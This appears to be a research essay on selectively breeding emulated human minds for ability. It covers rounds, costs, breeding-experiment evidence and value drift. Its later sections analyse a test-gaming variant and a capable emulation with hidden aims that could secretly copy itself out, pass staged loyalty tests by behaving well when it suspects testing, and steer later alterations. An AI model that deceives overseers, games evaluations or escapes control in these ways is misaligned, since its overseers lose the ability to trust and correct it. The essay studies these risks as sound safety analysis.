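A round requires *N·k·T* hours of experience, where *T* is the length of one test as the emulation experiences it. Hardware capacity, *H*, is the number of emulations the computers could run at human speed, so they supply 24*H* hours of experience a day. Therefore

*rounds per day = 24H / (N·k·T)*

The formula relies on running cost rising in proportion to speed, as Hanson expects, and on the laboratory freeing its computers after each round, which Shulman calls essential. A thousand losing variants left running at human speed would permanently occupy a laboratory that can run 1,000 emulations at that speed.

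If each test takes 100 hours, a round that tests a thousand variants once each takes about four days at a capacity of 1,000. At a capacity of one million, the laboratory could complete 240 rounds a day.

Some rounds take much longer than others, so the one with the largest gain is not always the best choice. The next table uses the same assumptions as before, a capacity of 1,000 and a price of $200 per hour of emulation, which is about what a senior professional costs.

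| What the laboratory tests | Gain per round | Time per round | Cost per IQ point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 variants, 6 times each | 0.67 | 1.25 days | $9 million |
| 1,000 variants once | 0.24 | 4.2 days | $83 million |
| 1,000 variants once, then the best 100 another 12 times | 2.65 | 9.2 days | $17 million |
| 1,000 variants, 13 times each | 2.84 | 54 days | $91 million |
| 1,000,000 variants once | 1.86 | 11.4 years | $11 billion |

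When hardware is scarce, many small rounds with careful testing are the best of these options. The winner of a 50-variant round would be worse than its template almost a third of the time, but the next round would start less than two days later. This comparison assumes that later rounds gain as much as the first, which breeding experiments would need to test. The prices are also optimistic. At $40,000 an hour, the estimate for current chips in the 2026 memo on emulation costs, every cost in the table would be 200 times higher.

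### The speed limit

More hardware can shorten a round only so far, because an emulation still has to sit each test. If an emulation can run at most *v* times as fast as a human, a round takes at least *T/v* hours. The 240 rounds a day in the earlier example require each copy to run at a thousand times human speed. At five times human speed, which the same memo gave as the likely maximum for current chips, a 100-hour test takes 20 hours, so the laboratory can complete at most 1.2 rounds a day.

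Large rounds are better when speed is the limit, because small ones would take just as long. With a capacity of one million and a maximum speed of five times human speed, the laboratory could run 200,000 tests at once. If it tested 10,000 variants 20 times each, it would gain about 4.2 points every 20 hours. Testing 50 variants six times each would also take 20 hours, but it would gain only 0.67 points and leave nearly all the computers idle.

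The speed limit matters most if ability shows only after a year of research. Testing a thousand variants for a year each takes 8.76 million hours. A laboratory with a capacity of 1,000 could complete one round a year. With a capacity of one million, it could finish a round in about nine hours, but only by running every copy a thousand times faster than a human. At five times human speed, a round would take 73 days however much hardware the laboratory had, so it could complete only five a year.

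At $200 an hour, this year-long test of a thousand variants would cost about $1.75 billion, so a laboratory would probably screen variants with short tests first and keep the year of research for a few finalists. That works only if the short tests predict which variants will do good research.

### What the tests should measure

IQ tests are the obvious short test, but they would stop being useful quite soon. An IQ score is essentially a rank within the human population. Only about one person in 30,000 reaches 160, which is four standard deviations above the average of 100, so test designers can find few people to try out questions hard enough for that level. Most tests therefore have a ceiling, and can't distinguish an emulation that can just answer every question from a variant that could answer much harder ones.

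Harder questions would remove the test's ceiling, but they would not give the higher scores a meaning. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* puts the highest of ten billion draws at about 6.4 standard deviations above average, which is an IQ of about 197. Above roughly that score there would be no people left to compare with, so if a laboratory gave a later variant an IQ of 250, nobody could say what the number meant.

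A laboratory would do better to compare each variant with its template, for example by timing both on problems that neither has seen. If the template needs four days and the variant needs three, the variant has improved, and this measure does not depend on any human population. Mathematics has plenty of problems with answers that are easy to check, but a laboratory breeding better managers or historians would have far fewer.

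Judging research takes more than checking proofs. Much of a mathematician's talent lies in choosing which problems to work on, and other mathematicians may need years to see whether the choice was good. If those judges are living people, running the emulations faster won't shorten the wait. Emulated judges could keep up, but they might share the tastes and blind spots of the lineage they are judging.

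Research is the most realistic test of ability, but it may also be the slowest and one of the least accurate. Good researchers often have bad years. Suppose the template has a 20% chance of making an important discovery in a year and a variant has a 22% chance. The laboratory would have to run about 3,300 copies of each for a year to be reasonably sure of the difference.

### What embryo selection can and cannot tell us

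Shulman later studied a kind of selection for which real data exist. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), he and Bostrom consider parents who use in vitro fertilisation and choose among their embryos by genetic score. In the abstract, quoted in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), they predict "significant impacts, but likely not drastic ones" over the next 50 years.

*Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) describes the simulation of ten million couples behind Shulman and Bostrom's estimates. In the simulation, choosing the best of ten embryos raised IQ by an average of 11.5 points over choosing at random. Shulman and Bostrom assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among a couple's embryos, towards the low end of the usual range for siblings. The gain formula gives the same answer if *m* is zero and the test is perfect, since 1.54 × 7.5 is 11.5. With the same assumptions,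 it gives 18.8 points for the best of a hundred and 24.3 for the best of a thousand.

Actual genetic scores are far from perfect. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, simulated embryos using the genomes of 919 young Greek men and a genetic score that explained 4.3% of the differences in their IQ. Choosing the best of ten embryos gained about 3 points, and the best of five about 2.5. Better scores have since raised the estimates. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* calculates a gain of 6 points from ten embryos with the best possible score of this type. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that the company Herasight has an IQ predictor that can gain 6 to 9 points.

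Some lessons carry over to emulations because Karavani and colleagues' approximate formula has the same structure as the one for emulations. The gain rises in proportion to the accuracy of the score, but only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of embryos. By this approximation, selecting from a thousand embryos would gain only about 1.7 times as much as selecting from ten. The exact values of *i* give a ratio of 2.1, which is still very little for a hundred times as many embryos.

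They also found that an imperfect score often picks the wrong candidate. In most of 28 large families with grown children, the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest. Genetic scores also work less well within families than in the general population, according to *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, which examined scores for breast cancer risk. Similarly, an IQ test is less accurate among similar variants than among strangers.

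The size of the gains from embryo selection does not carry over to emulations, because the average embryo is undamaged. Embryos differ in genetic variants inherited from parents who grew up and had children while carrying them. Natural selection has been removing the most harmful variants for many generations, so a couple's average embryo should do about as well as any other child of theirs, which makes *m* zero. No such process has filtered the changes that a laboratory makes to an emulation, so their *m* would be above zero.

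With embryo-like values for *m* and *σ*, testing a thousand variants once at an accuracy of 0.5 and choosing the best would gain 12 points per round, about fifty times as much as in the earlier example. But if the average harm were more than about five times the standard deviation, even a million perfectly tested variants would probably not include one better than the template.

A laboratory would have some control over *σ* and *m*, because it can choose the size of its changes. In Fisher's model, halving the size of a change halves the standard deviation *σ* but cuts the average loss *m* to a quarter. Suppose large changes lower intelligence by 12 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4. With a perfect test, the best of a thousand would gain just under 1 point. Changes half as large would lower intelligence by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the best of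 a thousand would gain 3.5. But the effects of smaller changes are harder to tell apart, so the laboratory would need more accurate tests to benefit from them.

It could soon replace its guesses for *m* and *σ* with estimates by testing a thousand variants twice each. Their average score would give *m* to within a fraction of a point, provided that it had also tested the template many times. The agreement between the two sets of scores would give *σ* almost as precisely. In the example, with 1,000 emulations running at once at $200 an hour each, those 2,000 tests would take about eight days and cost $40 million.

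## What breeding experiments show about many rounds of selection

Even if we can estimate the gain from one round of selection, the fiftieth round might not gain as much. Nobody can test this on emulations yet, but for more than a century breeders have chosen the best animals, plants and microbes of each generation to produce the next.

### Breeding animals for ability

In the 1920s Robert Tryon, a psychologist at Berkeley, began running rats through a maze and counting their wrong turns. He mated the rats that made the fewest errors with each other, and did the same with those that made the most. A machine recorded the runs, so the staff's expectations could not affect the scores. According to *Tryon's Rat Experiment*, the two strains' scores barely overlapped after seven generations.

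The "maze-bright" rats were not cleverer in general. In 1949 Lloyd Searle compared the strains on about thirty measures and found that the bright rats did no better on several other tests of learning. They were keener on the food reward, while the dull rats seemed afraid of the maze's moving parts. Tryon had selected partly for appetite and fearlessness. His measurements were very reliable, so repeating them would not have revealed this.

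Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, selected flies for remembering which of two flavours had been bitter. They offered the flies two fruit-flavoured jellies to lay eggs on, one of them laced with bitter quinine. Hours later they offered both flavours without quinine, and raised the next generation from eggs laid on the flavour that had never been bitter, so flies that remembered left more descendants. The populations were clearly better at remembering from about the fifteenth generation, and the experiment ran for 51. The flies also did better with flavours that the experimenters had not used for selection, so their improvement was less narrow than the rats'.

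Better learning came with drawbacks. When Mery and Kawecki made larvae compete for scarce food, fewer larvae from the improved lines survived than from unselected ones. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that the improved flies also lived about 15% shorter lives, and that flies bred for long life learned almost 40% less well when young. Such drawbacks vary between species. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection* describes parasitic wasps that learned better within ten generations, and *What are the costs of learning?* found only modest drawbacks in the same wasps.

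Selection for learning can also leave learning unchanged and alter another trait. In *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory*, Hamlin, Baumann and colleagues (2025) taught flies to associate a smell with sugar, then bred only from those that twice chose the correct arm of a Y-shaped maze. The selected flies chose correctly 52.2% of the time in the fourth generation and 52.1% in the tenth. Their climbing changed instead, because a fly had to climb to reach either arm. Inherited differences explained about 7% of the variation in learning scores but 61% of the variation in climbing. By the breeder's equation, equally strong selection on both would change climbing about nine times as much. An emulation laboratory that used long examinations might breed for stamina in the same way, if the changes it made to emulations affected stamina more than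 reasoning.

Researchers have also bred guppies directly for brain size. Weighing a guppy's brain kills the fish, so they let each pair breed first, then kept the offspring of the pairs with the largest and smallest brains for their body size. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* reports a 9% difference in brain size between females of the large-brained and small-brained lines after two generations. Large-brained females did better at a task that required telling two symbols from four. But compared with the small-brained lines, the large-brained lines had smaller guts, by about 20% in males and 8% in females, and 19% fewer offspring in their first brood.

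Critics doubted that the larger brains explained the better learning, but *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) defended that explanation. Later tests gave mixed results. In *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014), large-brained males learned a maze faster than small-brained males. By the fifth generation the gap in brain size had grown to 15.4%, yet *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reported that large- and small-brained females used the same strategies when the rewarded choice kept switching. All these figures compare large-brained lines with small-brained ones, so part of each difference may come from selection making the small-brained fish worse.

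### How long gains last

The longest-running selection experiment on a plant began in 1896, when Cyril Hopkins at the University of Illinois measured the oil and protein in 163 ears of maize and started separate lines from the highest and lowest. After a hundred generations, the high-oil line had gone from about 5% oil to about 20% and was still rising, although no founding ear had contained more than about 6%. The low-oil line stopped falling because its oil content was already close to zero.

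This is the best evidence that selection can go far beyond the starting range. But the founding plants differed in many genes, and crossing brought the useful versions together. A lineage copied from one scanned person has no such differences to combine, so it has to rely on new changes, as Richard Lenski's bacteria do.

In 1988 Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from almost identical cells. Every day researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where the cells multiply a hundredfold, over about 6.6 generations, before the sugar runs out. These bacteria reproduce without sex, so each cell is a copy of its parent apart from new mutations. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes samples. These work much like saved states, because they revive when thawed and researchers can make bacteria compete with their own ancestors. The populations had reached 82,500 generations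 in November 2025, according to the Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *LTEE Updates* (2025).

Researchers measure fitness, *w*, by growing two populations in one flask. If *w* is 1.7, the evolved bacteria double 1.7 times for each doubling of their ancestors. Two curves fitted the first 50,000 generations fairly well, where *t* is the number of generations:

- *w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)*, which levels off at about 1.7.
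- *w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950*, which keeps slowing down but has no ceiling.

Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations to test which of two curves better predicted fitness in later generations.

| Generations | Predicted gain with a ceiling | Predicted gain without one | Observed gain |
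|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

All nine populations were still improving, and their average gain was larger than either curve predicted. But progress was slow. On the second curve, fitness took about 14,000 generations to reach 1.5 and would take another 272,000 to reach 2, which is more than a century at the laboratory's pace.

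*Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) reanalysed the competitions using fitness per daily growth cycle instead of per generation. Both measures showed the same long upward trend, but they ranked the twelve populations differently at almost every point and gave different answers for which was fittest overall. An emulation laboratory could likewise be sure that its lineages were improving and still find that its choice of template depended on the measure it used.

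One generation of bacteria in a flask achieves much less than one round of selection among emulations, because a helpful mutation needs hundreds of generations to take over. In *Identification and dynamics of a beneficial mutation in a long-term evolution experiment*, Stanek, Cooper and Lenski (2009) traced one that spread between generations 500 and 1,500. A laboratory selecting emulations can do the equivalent in one round by copying the winner. In 2009 Jeffrey Barrick and colleagues found 45 mutations in a bacterium from generation 20,000, when the average population was about 55% fitter than its ancestor. If each mutation counts as a round, fitness rose about 1% per round, with much larger gains in the early rounds than in the late ones.

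Progress slowed mainly because useful mutations became rarer and their benefits smaller. In *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024) inserted DNA into every gene of the ancestor and of its descendants from generation 50,000. The share of harmful insertions hardly changed, while the share of helpful ones declined sharply. *Mutational robustness changes during long-term adaptation in laboratory budding yeast populations* reports a similar slowing in yeast.

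The bacteria could still improve quickly at something else. In *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history*, Donofrio, Blasius and colleagues (2026) bred bacteria from the original ancestor and from generation 50,000 for another 1,000 generations. On the usual food, the highly evolved bacteria gained only about 3%, which may have been chance. In flasks short of nitrogen instead of sugar, fitness rose by an average of 56%, a gain that had taken at least 20,000 generations in the main experiment.

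A laboratory whose gains were dwindling could therefore give its emulations new kinds of problems. It could also try new kinds of changes, since *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations* (Sane, Parveen and Agashe, 2025) explains that useful mutations run out fastest among the types an organism produces most often. But bacteria that get better at living with little nitrogen are improving at a task they were bad at, while anyone who wants an ever better number theorist needs further gains on the old task, where gains have become scarce.

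After about 31,000 generations, one population began to eat citrate, a chemical that had been in the flasks all along. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reran its evolution from frozen samples. Bacteria from later samples evolved the ability again several times, but the original ancestor never did, so earlier mutations must have made the ability easier to evolve. A laboratory that always restarted from its top scorer could unknowingly discard changes that would make later improvements easier.

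### When improvements compete

Suppose a thousand variants of the emulated mathematician include ten with different improvements, each of which adds one IQ point. If the laboratory keeps only the best variant, it gains one point and loses the other nine improvements until it finds them again.

The same thing happens in Lenski's flasks. Two cells with different helpful mutations cannot combine them, so their descendants compete until one group dies out. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes this competition as one of two reasons progress slows. The other is that a helpful mutation adds less to bacteria that are already fit.

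Sexual breeding avoids much of the waste, because two rats with different genes for good maze-running can have offspring that inherit both. In 2016 Michael McDonald, Daniel Rice and Michael Desai compared yeast populations that sometimes mated with others that never did. The mating populations adapted faster over about 1,000 generations, partly because mating separated helpful mutations from harmful ones in the same cell.

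A laboratory could combine improvements from different emulations without mating, because it would have a record of every deliberate change to the brain model and could make all ten changes in one fresh copy. Stanek and colleagues similarly moved a single mutation from an evolved population into the original ancestor, which raised its fitness by about 5%. None of the other eleven populations had acquired a mutation in that region of the genome in 20,000 generations, so all of them might have gained from a transfer. If changes to emulations transfer as easily, ten improvements could take one round instead of ten. Learned skills are harder to move, which is why Hanson doubts that separately trained copies could be merged.

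Combined improvements may add up to less than their sum. In 2011 Aisha Khan and colleagues built all 32 combinations of the first five helpful mutations from one of Lenski's populations, and found that most of the mutations helped less in fitter bacteria. In *Genetically idiosyncratic responses of Drosophila melanogaster populations to selection* (2006), Kawecki and Mery crossed five lines of flies that they had bred for learning. Six of the ten crosses learned worse than their parents, and four of those six showed no detectable learning.

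The flies' failure probably would not carry over to emulations, though. Different lines seem to have improved through different recessive genes, which work only when a fly inherits two copies. Crossing two lines gives the offspring just one copy of each. A laboratory editing an emulation would make both changes in full. Khan's result is more worrying because it doesn't depend on how bacteria reproduce.

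### Changes nobody chose

Copying a winner whole also copies traits that did not help it win. One of Lenski's populations had always formed white colonies on a certain test plate. At generation 80,000 a single red colony appeared among about a hundred white ones. By generation 80,500 about half were red, and a few hundred generations later all 54 colonies on the plate were red. The mutation behind the colour makes no difference to survival in the flasks, so it presumably spread because it arose in a cell with some other advantage. A harmless habit of one winning emulation, or a change in what it cares about, could spread through its lineage in the same way.

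A fox experiment seemed to show that some side effects of selection are predictable. In 1959 Dmitry Belyaev began breeding farm foxes in Siberia, choosing them only for how calmly they reacted to people. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups eagerly sought human contact, and by the twentieth, 35% did. Some foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails or patchy coats, which Belyaev and his colleague Lyudmila Trut attributed to the selection for tameness.

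In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out that the foxes' ancestors came from Canadian fur farms, where breeders had already selected for tameness and unusual coats, and that several of the supposed side effects predated the experiment. Trut and others disputed this. Both sides accept that the foxes became tamer. If Lord is right about the side effects, the foxes are weak evidence that selecting for one trait reliably produces a set of others.

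Selection can also do harm by rewarding success at others' expense. Lenski's bacteria outcompete their ancestors in a shared flask, but *The stagnation paradox* notes that they produced fewer cells than the ancestors when each grew separately. The harm can be fatal in laying hens. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) housed families of hens together and kept or rejected each family as a group. The yearly death rate fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, and eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237.

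Muir's paper compares the group-selected hens with unselected hens kept in single cages, whose death rate was almost the same, at 9.1%. It reports no line bred from the most productive individual hens, although popular accounts often say that he also bred one and that its birds killed each other.

*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes an experiment in which breeders selected two lines of quail for weight where the birds had to compete for food. In one line they counted only genes' effects on a bird's own weight, and in the other they also counted effects on its cage-mates. After 23 rounds, the first line had gained no weight and more of its birds were dying, while the second had gained about half a gram per round. *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* reports a later experiment in which weight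 rose ten times as fast when the birds shared cages with relatives as when they shared them with random birds.

An emulation laboratory could test each copy alone. This would stop variants from winning by hindering others, but it would reveal nothing about how they work together. If the winner will work in teams of its own copies, scoring a team of ten copies of each variant would be better. The copies in each team would be more closely related than any family of quail, but every test would need ten times the computing power.

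### The argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that intelligence did not become much harder for natural selection to improve. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take far longer than the step from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it should have if improvement had become much harder. Brain size also grew at a steady or even increasing rate. He adds that if returns had fallen sharply, other species should have nearly caught up with us.

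Selection on brains may have become much stronger, which would hide falling returns. Yudkowsky answers this objection with the mathematics of how mutations spread. A mutation that raises its bearer's expected number of descendants by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the population. Spreading takes about *2·ln(N)/s* generations in a population of size *N*. A mutation with a 3% advantage in a population of half a million therefore has about a 6% chance of spreading, and would take about 875 generations to do so.

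If a mutation's advantage fell from 3% to 0.3%, its chance of spreading would fall to 0.6%, and spreading would take 8,750 generations. With the same supply of mutations, a tenth as many would spread and each would add a tenth as much, so fitness would rise about a hundred times more slowly. The fossils show no such slowdown while brains were growing.

But *s* measures a mutation's effect on the number of descendants, not on intelligence. Suppose each mutation came to add half as much intelligence as before, while language and tools made any given increase in intelligence lead to twice as many extra descendants. Then *s* and the fossils would look the same, even though returns to selection had halved. Yudkowsky accepts that this could happen, for instance if everybody wanted the cleverest mate, but thinks it takes a "baroque interpretation" of the evidence to find falling returns. It seems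 quite likely, though, that intelligence became more valuable as there were more ways to use it.

The argument about competitors is even weaker. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and died out after modern humans reached their territory, so the lack of a close rival today does not mean there never was one. Human brains also seem to have stopped getting larger around 300,000 years ago. That could be because the pelvis limits the size of babies' heads, or because the benefits of larger brains no longer outweighed the drawbacks.

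Yudkowsky also considers whether the path to human intelligence looks easy only because nobody would exist to notice on a planet where evolution got stuck. He replies that the last few million years are too short to be likely to contain one of evolution's really improbable steps. This seems right, and his broader argument counts against the idea that human intelligence is just below a limit, but it is poor evidence that returns stayed constant.

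He also argues that engineers should find intelligence no harder to improve than evolution did, because they can plan ahead. Planning helps a laboratory that understands the brain, but one that alters emulations by trial and error loses most of this advantage.

### How far the results apply to emulations

Lenski's bacteria are the best guide to a lineage that starts from one person and keeps one winner per round. They suggest large early gains, then smaller ones that continue for a very long time. The maize shows how much further selection can go when it combines many improvements. A laboratory that transfers changes between copies might therefore do better than the bacteria, if the changes do not interfere with each other.

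Emulations would avoid some of these drawbacks, because they have no gut that could shrink and no larval stage in which they must compete for food. Selection could still make their abilities narrow, as it did with Tryon's rats, because that narrowness came from the test used to select the rats and not from their bodies.

The size of the gains in these experiments can't be used to predict gains in intelligence, because growth rate in bacteria and oil content in maize can't be converted into mathematical talent, and none of the experiments changed a brain that had already developed. They also lacked the feedback on which hopes of an intelligence explosion depend, in which each gain in ability makes further gains easier. Lenski's bacteria did not get better at producing useful mutations as they became fitter, except in a few populations whose mutation rate rose, and those populations did improve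 faster. A lineage of emulated neuroscientists might learn to choose its own changes well enough to avoid the slowdown seen in the bacteria, but no breeding experiment has tested that.

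## What else changes when ability is selected

Tryon bred rats for finding their way through a maze, and the rats that did best turned out to be keener on food. Selecting emulations for ability could change what they care about, which is more important. Such a change in a lineage over successive rounds is called value drift, and it could happen without anyone intending it.

Suppose the emulated mathematician does better geometry with a simulated stimulant, partly because hard problems now feel more rewarding, but seeing old friends feels duller by comparison. The laboratory scores only proofs, so this copy becomes the next template even if it neglects its friends. Every copy in the next round then starts out a little less interested in other people, including the copies that the staff leave unchanged for comparison. If another alteration reduces that interest further, the staff will see only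 the latest small difference. After many such rounds, the template might care only about mathematics, although no single round changed it much.

The brain's resilience offers little protection against this. One commentator argued that evolution made brains robust to things that happen to animals, such as ageing and injury, but not to changes possible only in software. A participant in *Superintelligence 14*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, pointed out that brain damage does sometimes alter character dramatically, and worried that new abilities might also upset a person's self-control.

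An emulation might become less human even before anyone selected it. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that if engineers fill gaps in their model by training it to perform well, the emulation could seem human for half a minute and then slowly become something else.

### How far values would drift

Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966), in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection*, wrote that selecting for one trait almost always changes others. Walsh (2018), in *Lecture 6*, gives the standard formula for the size of this side effect, which breeders call a correlated response:

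*CR = i · hₓ · h_y · ρ · σ_y*

Here breeders select for trait *x*, and *CR* is the resulting change in trait *y* after one generation. The selection intensity, *i*, is how many standard deviations above average the chosen parents are in *x*. The next two terms are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities. The genetic correlation, *ρ*, measures how closely inherited effects on the two traits go together, and *σ_y* is the standard deviation of *y* among the animals.

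The side effect is large if selection is strong, both traits are strongly inherited, the same genes affect both, and animals differ a lot in the second trait.

A copied emulation passes on everything, so *h_y* is 1, and the accuracy of the ability test, *a*, takes the place of *hₓ*. If *σᵥ* is the standard deviation of the alterations' effects on some motive, then

*shift in the motive per round = i · a · ρ · σᵥ*

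Nobody has measured *ρ* or *σᵥ* for a brain, so this example assumes a weak link. Alterations that improve reasoning tend slightly to reduce compassion, with a correlation of −0.1, and the standard deviation of their effects on compassion is a tenth of the standard deviation in compassion among ordinary people. A laboratory that tests a thousand variants thirteen times each has an *i* of 3.24 and an *a* of 0.9. Each round would then lower compassion by 0.03 human standard deviations, which nobody would notice. Thirty rounds would lower it by 0.87, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 19th. They would also add about 85 IQ points if the gain in ability stayed constant from round to round.

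Chance also shifts compassion, because with a correlation this weak the winner's compassion is almost a random draw from the thousand variants. It typically differs from the template's by about 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. The whole lineage inherits that difference, because a single copy founds the next round. Testing a million variants would not make the difference smaller, since there would still be only one winner. These random shifts partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the correlated shift grows in direct proportion.

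| Rounds | Fall in compassion from the correlation | Typical random drift, up or down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 30 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 1.0 |

For the first dozen rounds of selection, chance affects compassion more than its correlation with ability does. After thirty rounds, about one lineage in twenty would still be more compassionate than the person originally scanned.

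Random drift would occur even if ability and values were unrelated, and it would affect every motive. If a person had twenty independent motives that drifted like this for thirty rounds, there would be about a 75% chance that at least one moved by more than a standard deviation. Averaging the alterations of the ten best variants, instead of copying the single best one, would cut the random drift to about a third but leave most of the correlated shift in place.

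Estimating the correlation by looking at people would be a mistake. Walsh gives an example in which the parents chosen for one trait also exceed the average in a second trait by 5 units. Their offspring could be above, below or exactly at the average in the second trait, depending on the genetic correlation, even though its heritability of 0.3 would suggest that they exceed the average by 1.5. Similarly, if clever people were kinder than others, the reason might be their schooling or their comfortable lives, and altering a brain to make it cleverer could still make it crueller.

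### Illness, changed values and exploiting the test

A winning variant could be the wrong one to copy for three quite different reasons, and the staff would need different checks for each.

A variant selected for ability might be mentally ill, since an alteration could make it ill and still leave it with high scores. A mildly manic mathematician, for example, might do excellent work for a month. Illness would usually show in sleep, mood and relationships, or in copies that start identical and soon behave very differently from one another. A variant that cannot control its behaviour also cannot hide the problem for long. The main difficulty is that some illnesses take months or years to appear. The laboratory could let a few copies of each winning variant live for several years before using that variant as a template.

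A variant could also score well by exploiting the test, for example by learning which style of proof the examiners like or guessing answers from the way they set questions. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes this as a general risk of powerful search, which may find something that meets the formal criterion but not the searchers' intent. The remedy is to change the test. If a variant solves 80% of the usual problems but only 50% of those set by another laboratory, while its template solves 50% of both, the variant has improved at the test but not at mathematics. More intelligent variants could find subtler tricks, but they would still fail to solve problems that matter outside the laboratory.

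The most dangerous emulation to select would be able and sane but have different aims from the staff's. Its proofs would be correct, it would sleep well, and it would do just as well on another laboratory's problems. The difference would show only when it had to choose between its own aims and the staff's, for instance if it could secretly copy itself to an outside computer.

Greater intelligence helps a variant with different aims seem loyal, though it gives an ill variant little help in seeming well. A clever variant can work out what the examiners hope to see, notice when a situation looks staged, and keep its story consistent for longer. Its advice also becomes harder to judge. If a brilliant emulated neuroscientist with new aims recommends an alteration for the next round, the staff may be unable to tell whether it will improve reasoning or make later copies share those aims.

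### What partly changed values might lead to

The supporters who proposed running an evolutionary algorithm on emulations accepted that it could corrupt their values, but thought it might still be safer than designing a superhuman AI from scratch. They expected a designed AI to lead either to the best achievable future or to human extinction. An emulation starts with human values and might lose only some of them, so they thought a middling future was much more likely with emulations. They conceded that outcomes worse than extinction were also slightly more likely, because humans are capable of malice.

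One critic thought this far too optimistic. A damaged human mind might lose its compassion but keep its sadism or desire for power, and it might still want people around, whereas a mind with no human values might kill everyone because it had no use for them. The critic could imagine a middling outcome only if a slight change in goals led to a similarly slight change in results.

A supporter replied that this depends on how the goals change. If a lineage stops caring about something, the result gets worse as the lineage gains power. If it only cares somewhat less, it might eventually have enough power to satisfy that goal almost completely along with all its others, just as a billionaire who prefers boats to gardens can have both. The critic called this ludicrous when the goals are empathy and sadism, and the supporter answered that most pairs of goals are not directly opposed.

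That answer is true, but it doesn't address the pair that worried the critic. The exchange reflects a wider disagreement over whether value is fragile, meaning that getting human values slightly wrong would make the result almost worthless, just as one wrong digit makes a phone number useless. *Superintelligence 14* notes that how far this is true is controversial.

The drift calculation suggests that the supporter may be right about short programmes and the critic about long ones. Ten rounds would lower compassion a little, the kind of change the supporter had in mind. A hundred rounds would lower it by 2.9 standard deviations on average, close to what the critic feared. Only about one person in 500 would be less compassionate than the resulting lineage.

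Another participant argued that even the worst case would not be so bad. The emulation that took over would still be human, and since most people dislike being alone, it would create simulated people for company. Someone replied that Hanson expects the people copied most to be introverted workaholics. An emulation that did want company might still treat the people it created badly.

### Going slowly and stopping early

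The same supporters suggested long intervals between rounds of selection, so that each improved generation would have time to study the process and find ways of raising intelligence that do less damage to values. Eventually a generation might know how to improve itself with hardly any further drift in its values.

This could work if understanding grew faster than corruption. If each round caused half as much drift as the one before, the total could never exceed twice the drift of the first round. But a generation will protect the values it has, which may not be those of the person first scanned. A lineage that had lost some of its compassion might preserve what was left very well and see no reason to restore the rest. The early rounds therefore matter most, but they are also when the emulations least understand what they are doing.

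The calendar time needed for study depends on how fast the emulations run. At a thousand times human speed, a subjective year of study after each of thirty rounds would add about eleven days to the programme. At five times human speed it would add six years, and a laboratory would wait that long only if it trusted its rivals to wait too.

Stopping early is simpler, and the supporters' idea of switching from breeding emulations to having them design an AI with good values would allow it. Stopping after ten rounds instead of thirty would avoid two-thirds of the correlated shift in compassion, but only about 40% of the random drift. Nobody knows whether ten rounds would produce minds clever enough to design such an AI. The emulations might also build their own altered values into the AI, which would make a small drift permanent and far more influential.

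### Testing for loyalty and returning to a saved state

Shulman suggested determining a copy's loyalties through exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations, and direct observation of the software it runs on. He wanted a workforce whose motives its owners could trust. The owners would then maintain that workforce with fresh copies of one saved state.

Returning workers to a saved state is a good way to stop them from drifting, because it removes changes that come from experience. It does much less for a breeding programme, because selection changes the brain model itself. A laboratory that goes back to the state before an alteration also loses the gain in ability. If it makes the same alteration in a younger saved state, it also repeats any damage the alteration did to values.

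Saved states are more useful as a baseline. Suppose luck shifts scores on a test of compassion by about 0.3 standard deviations. A typical round changes compassion by only 0.1 standard deviations, so the staff would have to test about 70 copies of the new template and 70 of the previous one to be fairly sure of seeing the difference. After thirty rounds, the latest template typically differs from the person first scanned by about one standard deviation, and testing a single copy of each would probably be enough.

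The original could also act as a judge. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* points out that people could preserve entire emulated minds, using digital error correction to prevent decay, and ask them about future choices. The laboratory could run the copy of the mathematician saved before the first round and ask whether they would be happy to become the latest version. But the original could judge only what it understood, and its successor might be much better at arguing.

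The staff can put the same copy through hundreds of staged situations without it remembering any of them, which no employer or secret service has ever been able to do with a person. If a disloyal copy gave itself away in one of every hundred situations on average, 500 of them would expose it with a probability of over 99%. That works only if its mistakes are random. A copy that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would pass all 500, for the same reason that repeating a biased geometry test does not remove the bias.

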